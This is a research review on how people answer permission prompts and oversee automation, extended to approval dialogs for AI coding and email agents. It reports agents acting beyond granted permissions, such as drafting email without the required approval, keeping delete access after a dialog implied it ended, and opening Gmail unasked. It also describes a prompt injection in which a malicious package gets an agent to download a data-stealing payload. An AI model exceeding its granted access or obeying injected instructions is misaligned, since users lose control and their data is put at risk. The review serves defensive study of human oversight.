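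The researchers gave modified phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources and saved occasional screenshots. Participants later looked at their screenshots, learned what an app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people wanted to block at least one.

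Participants' answers depended heavily on the situation. They wanted to block 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of requests from apps that weren't visible. The type of permission added nothing useful to a statistical model of these answers that already included the app, its visibility and the individual user. A dialog that names only the type, such as "location", therefore leaves out most of the information people use to decide.

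When participants wanted to block a request, just over half the time they thought it was irrelevant to what the app did. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. About a third of the time, they considered the data too private to share, whether or not the app needed it. Participants rarely knew about these requests without help. When they tried to pick out from a list what the app had been accessing, they were right in only 24% of the cases where they later said they would block the request.

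Asking once, at first use, solves only part of this problem. About three quarters of the requests came when the app showed no visible sign of running, so someone who allows location access while looking at a map may not expect the app to keep checking all night. Asking every time would be impractical, because apps requested the most sensitive permissions 213 times an hour on average. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested asking again only when the circumstances change, and their follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed a machine-learning model to detect such changes.

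The 35% figure probably overstates how often people would refuse in practice, because participants answered afterwards, when blocking a request couldn't break an app they wanted to use. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks, after Android had begun asking for permissions at the moment of use. They accepted 84% of requests. One of the main reasons they gave straight after a decision was whether the app should need the permission, so prompts at the moment of use seem to get some people to compare the request with the task.

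Right after granting a permission, participants were comfortable with 90% of their decisions. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants about access that apps on their phones already had, but described the data instead of naming the permission, such as an app knowing who was calling them. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of these cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the later questions also covered apps that people had installed before the study. Still, the result is consistent with people granting permissions without connecting them to consequences.

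### Warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people don't always ignore what a dialog contains, though one could conclude from the Android studies that they do. It analysed 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Malware warnings appear before a site that may infect the computer, phishing warnings before one that may trick people into giving away information, and SSL warnings when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

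| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which users ignored far more often than Firefox's, but only part of that 37-point gap comes from the design. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so one person returning to the same misconfigured site could add many clicks to Chrome's total. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the table excludes those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) cites a later field experiment that attributed a third to a half of the difference between the browsers to the design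 of the warnings.

Some evidence also suggests that people read the warnings. Chrome's main text described what was wrong with the site's security certificate, and users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox put this information in a second dialog, where the type of error made little difference to whether people continued.

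Hardly anyone looked for more detail in browser warnings. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If a permission includes the power to delete files and this appears only behind a "Learn more" link, almost nobody will see it.

These rates don't apply to permission prompts. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, and heeding one usually means skipping a single website. Most permission prompts are for harmless actions, and they interrupt work the user asked for. The browser data still show that people will act on a dialog that is clear and usually correct, even when it interrupts them.

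### Changing the answer without improving understanding

People can heed a warning without understanding it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to make Chrome's SSL warning easier to understand or, failing that, to get more people to heed it. They removed the jargon, gave examples of the data at risk, made the button for leaving bright blue, and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

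A field experiment with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition separated the effect of the wording from that of the layout. People heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with new text in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with both new text and a new layout. After Chrome adopted the new warning for everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the improvement.

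The new text did much less for comprehension. In a separate survey, people chose whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the mail (the correct answer) or give the computer malware. Only 38% of those who saw Chrome's old text answered correctly, and the new text raised this to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. When people who saw the new text were asked what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on Bank of America's website, only 18% gave the intended answer, bank statements. Another 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

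This may be good enough for a browser warning, because leaving the site is nearly always the cautious choice, but no single answer to a permission prompt is right nearly every time. Stronger encouragement to refuse would stop some harmful requests, but it would also lead users to refuse more legitimate ones. In signal detection terms, layout mostly changes the user's criterion (how readily they refuse) rather than their sensitivity (how well they tell harmful requests from legitimate ones).

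Cookie banners often use layout to push people towards accepting. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) tested one common technique on 150 university students in two countries. Some participants saw a consent dialog with a highlighted button that accepted cookies for every purpose, whatever boxes they had ticked. They agreed to more purposes than the control group and were less able to recall what they had chosen. When reminded of their choices, they regretted them more often and rated the dialog as more deceptive. Listing three purposes instead of one made no significant difference.

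Field evidence also suggests that layout and defaults matter a great deal. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie banners. Even without manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. The most effective manipulation was hiding some options behind an extra click. A later paper on this work, *Designing Consent* (2026), adds that many people dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. A permission prompt also needs a default for users who close it, and the safer one is to refuse.

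Extra clicks seemed to matter less for browser warnings. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Extra clicks may matter less to people who want to reach a particular website because they have already made up their minds, while people who only want a banner to disappear click whatever is closest. A user who gets a permission prompt in the middle of a task is probably more like the people dismissing a banner.

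### What AI agents let users set

Even a clear dialog can only help users with the choices the product offers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents that allow different rules for different users. Five predict suitable permissions from the task or other context and don't let the user specify anything. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed list of options, such as "always", "once" and "never"; one system does both. Three use labels that mark data as private or public, two let users combine conditions into structured rules, and one accepts complete programs. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards.

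Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They connected each chatbot to a test Gmail account and gave each desktop agent access to a local folder. They ran tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agents had lost it.

| Product | What the user could set | What the user couldn't set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Whether "Needs approval" always led to a prompt |
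| ChatGPT, chat mode (chatbot) | Approve or refuse each action that required permission | Approval in advance |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | Removal of access from a session that already had it |
| Codex (desktop agent) | Approve actions personally or turn on an automated reviewer | Automated review for some tools but not others |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (agent with a remote browser) | Nothing | Any limit on what the agent did in the browser |

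ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission dialog for users to learn from. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. The other four products offered some control, mostly by asking the user about actions one at a time.

In two products, even a user who read everything carefully would have formed a false belief. When set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably assume from the lack of a prompt that Claude had done nothing.

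In Claude Cowork, the dialog for deleting files implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task. New sessions did start without it, but if the user reopened the old session, it still had the permission. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently remove the access only through the computer's own security settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

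These tests covered only a few tasks, and nobody outside the companies could inspect how the products made their decisions. Companies also update agents often, so some of these details may already have changed. But the problems with Claude and Cowork differ in kind from those with Android's installation screen, where people missed or misread a mostly accurate list. Better wording in Claude and Cowork would help only if the products also behaved as described.

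### Rewriting one request

Felt, Ha and colleagues recommended that permission dialogs describe risks instead of resources. For example, they suggested replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The new wording is easier to understand, but it can mislead users because it doesn't mention that an app with internet access can also send their information to its maker. Many people would consider that the more serious risk.

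A fuller description would cover what changes, who is affected and whether the user can undo it. Suppose again that an assistant needs to list last month's travel receipts and requests full access to a mailbox. The table gives four hypothetical ways to word the request.

| Version | Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Allow mail.full for this account?" | Almost everything, unless the user knows the term |
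| Resource | "Allow full access to your email?" | That access includes sending and deleting |
| Single risk | "Allow the assistant to delete your email?" | Reading and sending |
| Consequence | "The assistant will be able to read, send and permanently delete any of your email. That includes messages other people sent you in confidence, and people will think its messages come from you. You can't undo sending or permanent deletion. Access lasts until you turn it off." | Why the assistant needs this, how likely harm is, and how an attacker could exploit it |

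The technical version is the least useful to most people but the most exact, because a programmer can look up what "mail.full" covers. The consequence version is less exact. For example, it leaves unclear whether the assistant can also change the mailbox's settings, such as a rule that forwards mail to another address.

Spelling out what a permission allows makes it much easier to spot a request that doesn't fit the task. Listing receipts doesn't require sending or deleting mail, and irrelevance was the most common reason people in the study by Wijesekera and colleagues gave for wanting to block something. People who don't know what "Mail.full" means can't see the mismatch from that label.

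The consequence version is 47 words long, and it still doesn't mention password-reset links or the hidden instructions that a stranger's email might contain. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues faced the same trade-off between completeness and brevity, and chose brevity because people often read none of a long text. A shorter version could mention only the powers that the task doesn't require: "To list your receipts, the assistant wants permission to send and delete your email." But something has to judge what the task requires, and if the agent does so, the user depends on the agent's own account of its request.

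Some requests are harder to translate into consequences. Designers can describe full mailbox access once, because it always allows the same things. But a command's effect depends on the files it touches, so the product would have to work out the consequences each time and could get them wrong.

None of these studies tested wording like this on users of AI agents. The SSL experiment suggests the effect would be modest, since new text alone raised the share of people who heeded the warning by 1.2 percentage points. A good test would adapt the Android study's question about text messages by asking users, after they answer the prompt, whether the assistant can now send mail in their name. Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because a brighter "Refuse" button could increase them without teaching users anything.

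## Why does attention fade when approvals repeat?

A user may read a permission dialog carefully the first time and barely glance at it the fiftieth. Two separate effects can cause this. One is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a dialog the more often they see it, whatever it contains. The other is the low-prevalence effect, in which people looking for something that seldom appears tend to miss it when it does.

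Someone who reviewed 100 identical-looking dialogs, half of them dangerous, would face only habituation. Users of AI agents usually face both habituation and the effect of danger being rare, because their prompts look alike and nearly all of them are harmless.

### Habituation to a repeated warning

One theory of habituation is that the brain forms a mental model of something when a person first sees it, then automatically compares later sightings with that model. The closer the match, the weaker the response. If this applies to dialogs, attention should partly recover after a break, as the model fades. A dialog that keeps changing its appearance should also hold attention longer, because it matches the model less closely. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested these predictions in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

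In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. They looked at pictures of security warnings and other software, and rated how serious each warning was. Each of the 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, and the other half changed in appearance, for instance by turning red or zooming in.

Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and the average per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline, which was slower for warnings that changed. The researchers mixed in new pictures every day, which let them separate habituation from tiredness.

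Attention starts to fade almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that visual processing dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

Someone who pays less attention to a warning may still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. The second experiment by Vance and colleagues therefore measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting, and students who broke it too often risked losing course credit.

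At first, the students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, those who always saw the same dialog refused 55%, and those whose dialog kept changing appearance refused 76%.

In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing by about 2.7% for students with the unchanging dialog. That effect is small, but the students saw about 71 warnings on average, enough to lower a refusal rate of 89% to 54%. The odds of refusing were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

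Rarity can't explain the decline, because about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The "crying wolf" effect is a more plausible explanation. Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't signal real harm. This could account for the 11-point decline among students who saw changing dialogs. But because it was equally true for both groups, it doesn't explain why the decline was 21 points larger in the other group.

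Vance and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people responded to a familiar dialog without taking in what it said. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its contents, and only 14% noticed immediately. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed that people remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different. A user who has approved 30 harmless commands could easily approve a harmful one in the same way.

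### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the low-prevalence effect in a laboratory study of visual search. Later studies found it among trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often mammogram readers missed the same cancers in ordinary clinical screening, where cancer is rare, and in a set of images where it was common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other set, according to a summary of the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

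People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a user alert to commands that delete files might still miss a less familiar danger, such as a command that uploads a password file.

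Reviewing email is closer to answering permission prompts. In *Hacking The Human*, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. The researchers call this a prevalence paradox, because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the ones that remain. Similarly, users may become less likely to notice a dangerous request as an agent becomes more reliable.

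Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when targets are rare, or they may need stronger evidence before they report one, which signal detection theory calls a change of criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. Both groups saw the same number of displays, so repetition can't explain a difference between them.

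After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of this effect. Dewis and colleagues doubt that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because the statistical evidence was sometimes borderline and two decades of earlier research points to other causes. The study also relied on participants' own reports, and asking for them so often may have brought people's attention back to the search.

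Becker and colleagues tested the effect of adding targets. In one group, 50 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the 250, all containing a T and followed by feedback. This raised the overall share of displays with a target to 25%. In that block, the students found more of the original targets without raising more false alarms. Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the improvement came from the higher frequency of targets and not from the feedback alone. The improvement was largely confined to targets that resembled the extra ones.

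None of these people were reviewing commands. Anyone who looks straight at a letter T will recognize it, but a user can read every character of a dangerous command and still think it is ordinary.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

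Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester or only auto mode stopped, and the rest of this table is derived from those figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
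| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second reviewer would have been most useful.

The testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could have caused this decline, because by then a tester had answered at least 50 similar dialogs. Rarity could have caused it too, because the dangerous command made up less than 2% of those dialogs. Tiredness or a wish to finish may also have contributed. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it didn't vary how the prompts looked or how many of them were dangerous.

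Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to insert the command, or how many testers were in each group. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the fastest clickers, repetition would explain less of the decline than it seems to.

Fading attention within a session can't be the main reason for the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, while others may have read the command without seeing the danger. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a short command can hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your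 Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

It is also unclear whether the later testers had become worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve, because Anthropic reports no false-refusal rate. Suppose that early testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the share of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. With a catch rate of 17%, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.9. The late catch rate of 5% is consistent with very different explanations:

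| Late false-refusal rate (hypothetical) | Late d' | Explanation for the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | Testers told harmful from harmless as well as before, but approved more readily |
| 3% | 0.2 | Testers could barely tell harmful from harmless |

The setting probably made the testers less careful than real users would be. None of their own code or data was at risk, and anyone who assumed the test environment was safe had little reason to refuse. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

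Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more careful users would probably only narrow it. The 13.6% figure is a poor guide to how well people protect their own files.

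The software developer Simon Willison responded the next day. He agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidental damage. Anthropic had cited an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

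Willison gave the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some "model files" before running its tests. The download is a second package that steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this. Even an alert person reading the prompt would probably miss it too, because the command looks like an ordinary setup step.

### What users do with everyday prompts

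Users are similarly willing to approve in Anthropic's usage data. They approve 97% of permission prompts, though it's unclear from this rate how many approvals are mistakes. They reject 39% of plans, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, so they could still miss a dangerous step.

Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, so users have less opportunity to habituate to them. A user who wants changes to four plans in ten has good reason to read each one. We would expect the difference between the two figures if attention fades when prompts are frequent and problems are rare, but also if users read everything carefully and seldom find anything wrong with a command.

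Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules it considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing anything run through Python.

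These figures are poor evidence of habituation, since someone who clicks "don't ask again" has noticed the dialog and decided to get rid of it. They do affect how to interpret the 97%, which covers only the prompts people still see. Counting actions users had approved in advance would make the overall approval rate higher.

Some people have regretted turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 of those reports involved automatic approval. According to the researchers, some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

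### Carelessness or a reasonable response?

Developers can be careful about their work and still click through permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers seem to save their attention for the finished code, where they expect to find problems. But an agent can read a secret file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

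Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to explain why attention fades. Perhaps the developers who knew use agents more, and so have heard more stories and answered more approval prompts.

Some of the decline in checking could be a sensible response to an agent's good record. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of changes written by people in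 the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has fewer comments to make, even after reading every line. The researchers couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had. Even the later approval rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts, so reviewers were not simply approving everything.

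Wolfe thinks it is natural to give up early when searching for rare things. "If they are never there, you don't spend your time hunting," he told Scientific American in *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, using berries as his example. The earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile supports his view for low-stakes requests. With its invented costs, even a $5,000 loss wouldn't justify reading each request if reading caught only 5% of the bad ones.

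However, Anthropic's 5% is a poor guide to how much a particular user would gain by reading, because it averages over everyone who answered, including people who never looked at the command. If one tester in ten read the command and half of those readers refused, the catch rate would be 5% overall but 50% among readers.

The app-store experiment also shows that people stop checking for reasons other than deciding it isn't worth the effort. The students knew which permissions to refuse, and at the end they still rated those permissions 6.0 out of 7 for concern, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. They lost little by refusing, since they could choose another app. Yet the students whose dialog never changed went from accepting about one forbidden app in eight to accepting almost half.

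Users can safely skip harmless prompts only if they can recognise the dangerous ones without reading them. When every prompt looks the same, they can't, so a user who has stopped reading routine requests will miss the dangerous ones too. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A company that widened an agent's access because its user had approved the last 200 requests could be relying on approvals given out of exhaustion.

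## What did research on earlier automation find about overtrust?

Psychologists and engineers studied overtrust for decades before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands. They mostly studied people who supervised machines, such as pilots and plant operators, or students doing simplified versions of those jobs.

### Why a better machine can have a worse supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This usually includes noticing when the machine goes wrong and taking over.

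An operator who only watches gradually loses the skill to take over, because skills fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and keep correcting. Someone who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the machine fails, which is also when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual.

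Operators also lack context when they suddenly have to take over from a machine. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A sudden takeover leaves no time for that. A permission prompt can put a user in the same position, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps since the user last looked.

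Watching more closely isn't a realistic solution. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

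Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only check whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called judging the decisions an impossible task when the plant had installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. But a system can become safer overall even if its supervisor gets worse. Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so two get through. A better machine fails once in 1,000 actions, and its supervisor, now out of practice, catches only 30% of failures, so 0.7 get through on average. When the machine fails a tenth as often, the new arrangement can be worse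 only if the old supervisor caught more than 90% of the old machine's failures.

This calculation treats all failures as equally serious, but the failures that remain may be worse. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An operator who is out of practice may then take longer to limit the damage.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

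In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate something without considering how it will affect the people who work with it.

Bainbridge knew of a plant whose operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. This is an example of disuse, or possibly of the wish for control discussed earlier.

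According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Even with an alarm this accurate, only about one warning in 26 is genuine. If an agent asks about every command, only one prompt in 500 concerns a dangerous command. Users who click "don't ask again" are responding much as Parasuraman and Riley would predict.

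The concept of abuse places some of the responsibility on the product's designers. If an agent asks the user about everything its software can't classify, the user's job is a by-product of the software's limitations. Parasuraman and Riley argued that this kind of design can promote misuse and disuse.

### Monitoring a machine that never surprises anyone

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor automation less well when its reliability stays the same. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

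After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

The problem appeared when reliability was constant and people had other work to do, so the experiment doesn't show that reliable machines make people careless in general. Users of AI agents often have other work too, since people commonly delegate a task to get on with something else. Someone whose only job was to review an agent's actions might do better, at least for a while.

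Bainbridge warned against deliberately making automation less consistent by adding computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted test prompts that do nothing when approved, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, would avoid real failures but could still annoy people.

### Following an aid against the evidence

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

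*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was silent for six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

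The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. Some figures were calculated by subtraction from the averages in Skitka's report. When the aid was silent, any response counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
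| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

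Even so, the aid improved the overall score. The 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this holds only for the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those events but about 11 more on the others, so the aid did more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 was over 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake elsewhere. For an AI agent that saves a few minutes on most tasks but occasionally deletes something irreplaceable, the ratio could easily be far higher.

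The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but on average they guessed about 81% and 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an overtrust account of automation bias, in which people follow a machine because they overestimate it, and a heuristic account, in which they follow it as a mental shortcut. Skitka's students underestimated the machine and followed it anyway, which fits the heuristic account better than overtrust alone. Telling such people how often an agent makes mistakes might not change much, since they may already expect more mistakes than it makes.

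In a 2012 review of automation bias that focused on healthcare, Goddard and colleagues noted that computer advice usually improves clinicians' decisions overall but can lead them into errors when it is wrong.

### When does inattention count as complacency?

Researchers call insufficient monitoring of automation "complacency", but they disagree about how to tell when monitoring is insufficient. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to limited attention. Tasks people must do by hand compete for that attention with tasks a machine seems to be handling. This fits the 1993 experiment, where complacency disappeared when monitoring was people's only task.

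Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A sensible person checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each check costs k, failures begin at an average rate of λ per hour, and each failure does D of damage per hour until someone notices. If the supervisor checks every T hours, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average, so:

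cost per hour = k/T + λ × D × T/2

The cost is lowest when:

T = √(2k / (λ × D))

Say a check costs $1, a failure does $50 of damage an hour, and the system fails once every 100 hours. The best policy is to check every two hours. If the system becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval is 20 hours. The total cost of checks and damage then falls from $1 an hour to 10 cents, even though supervision looks worse because each failure goes unnoticed for ten hours on average instead of one.

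To show complacency, researchers need to compare how often people look with how often they should, not just count missed failures. Still, optimal checking doesn't fully explain the experiments. In the 1993 experiment, some of the participants with constant reliability had automation that was consistently poor, and an optimal supervisor would have watched it closely. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid didn't follow the moving target any better than the others, so there is no sign that they put the attention they saved into that task. The students with the aid also estimated that it would fail to announce about a fifth of events, which is a good reason to keep looking at the gauges. But they were taking part for course credit, so a missed event may have mattered very little to them.

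The model assumes that a failure continues until the next check, which isn't always true of AI agents. A user who reads one prompt in ten will probably discover an agent that keeps misbehaving. But if the agent makes a single harmful request, that user has a 90% chance of approving it unread, and checking later can't recover a leaked password. Occasional checking is therefore reasonable for ongoing or reversible problems, but much less so for a single action that nobody can undo.

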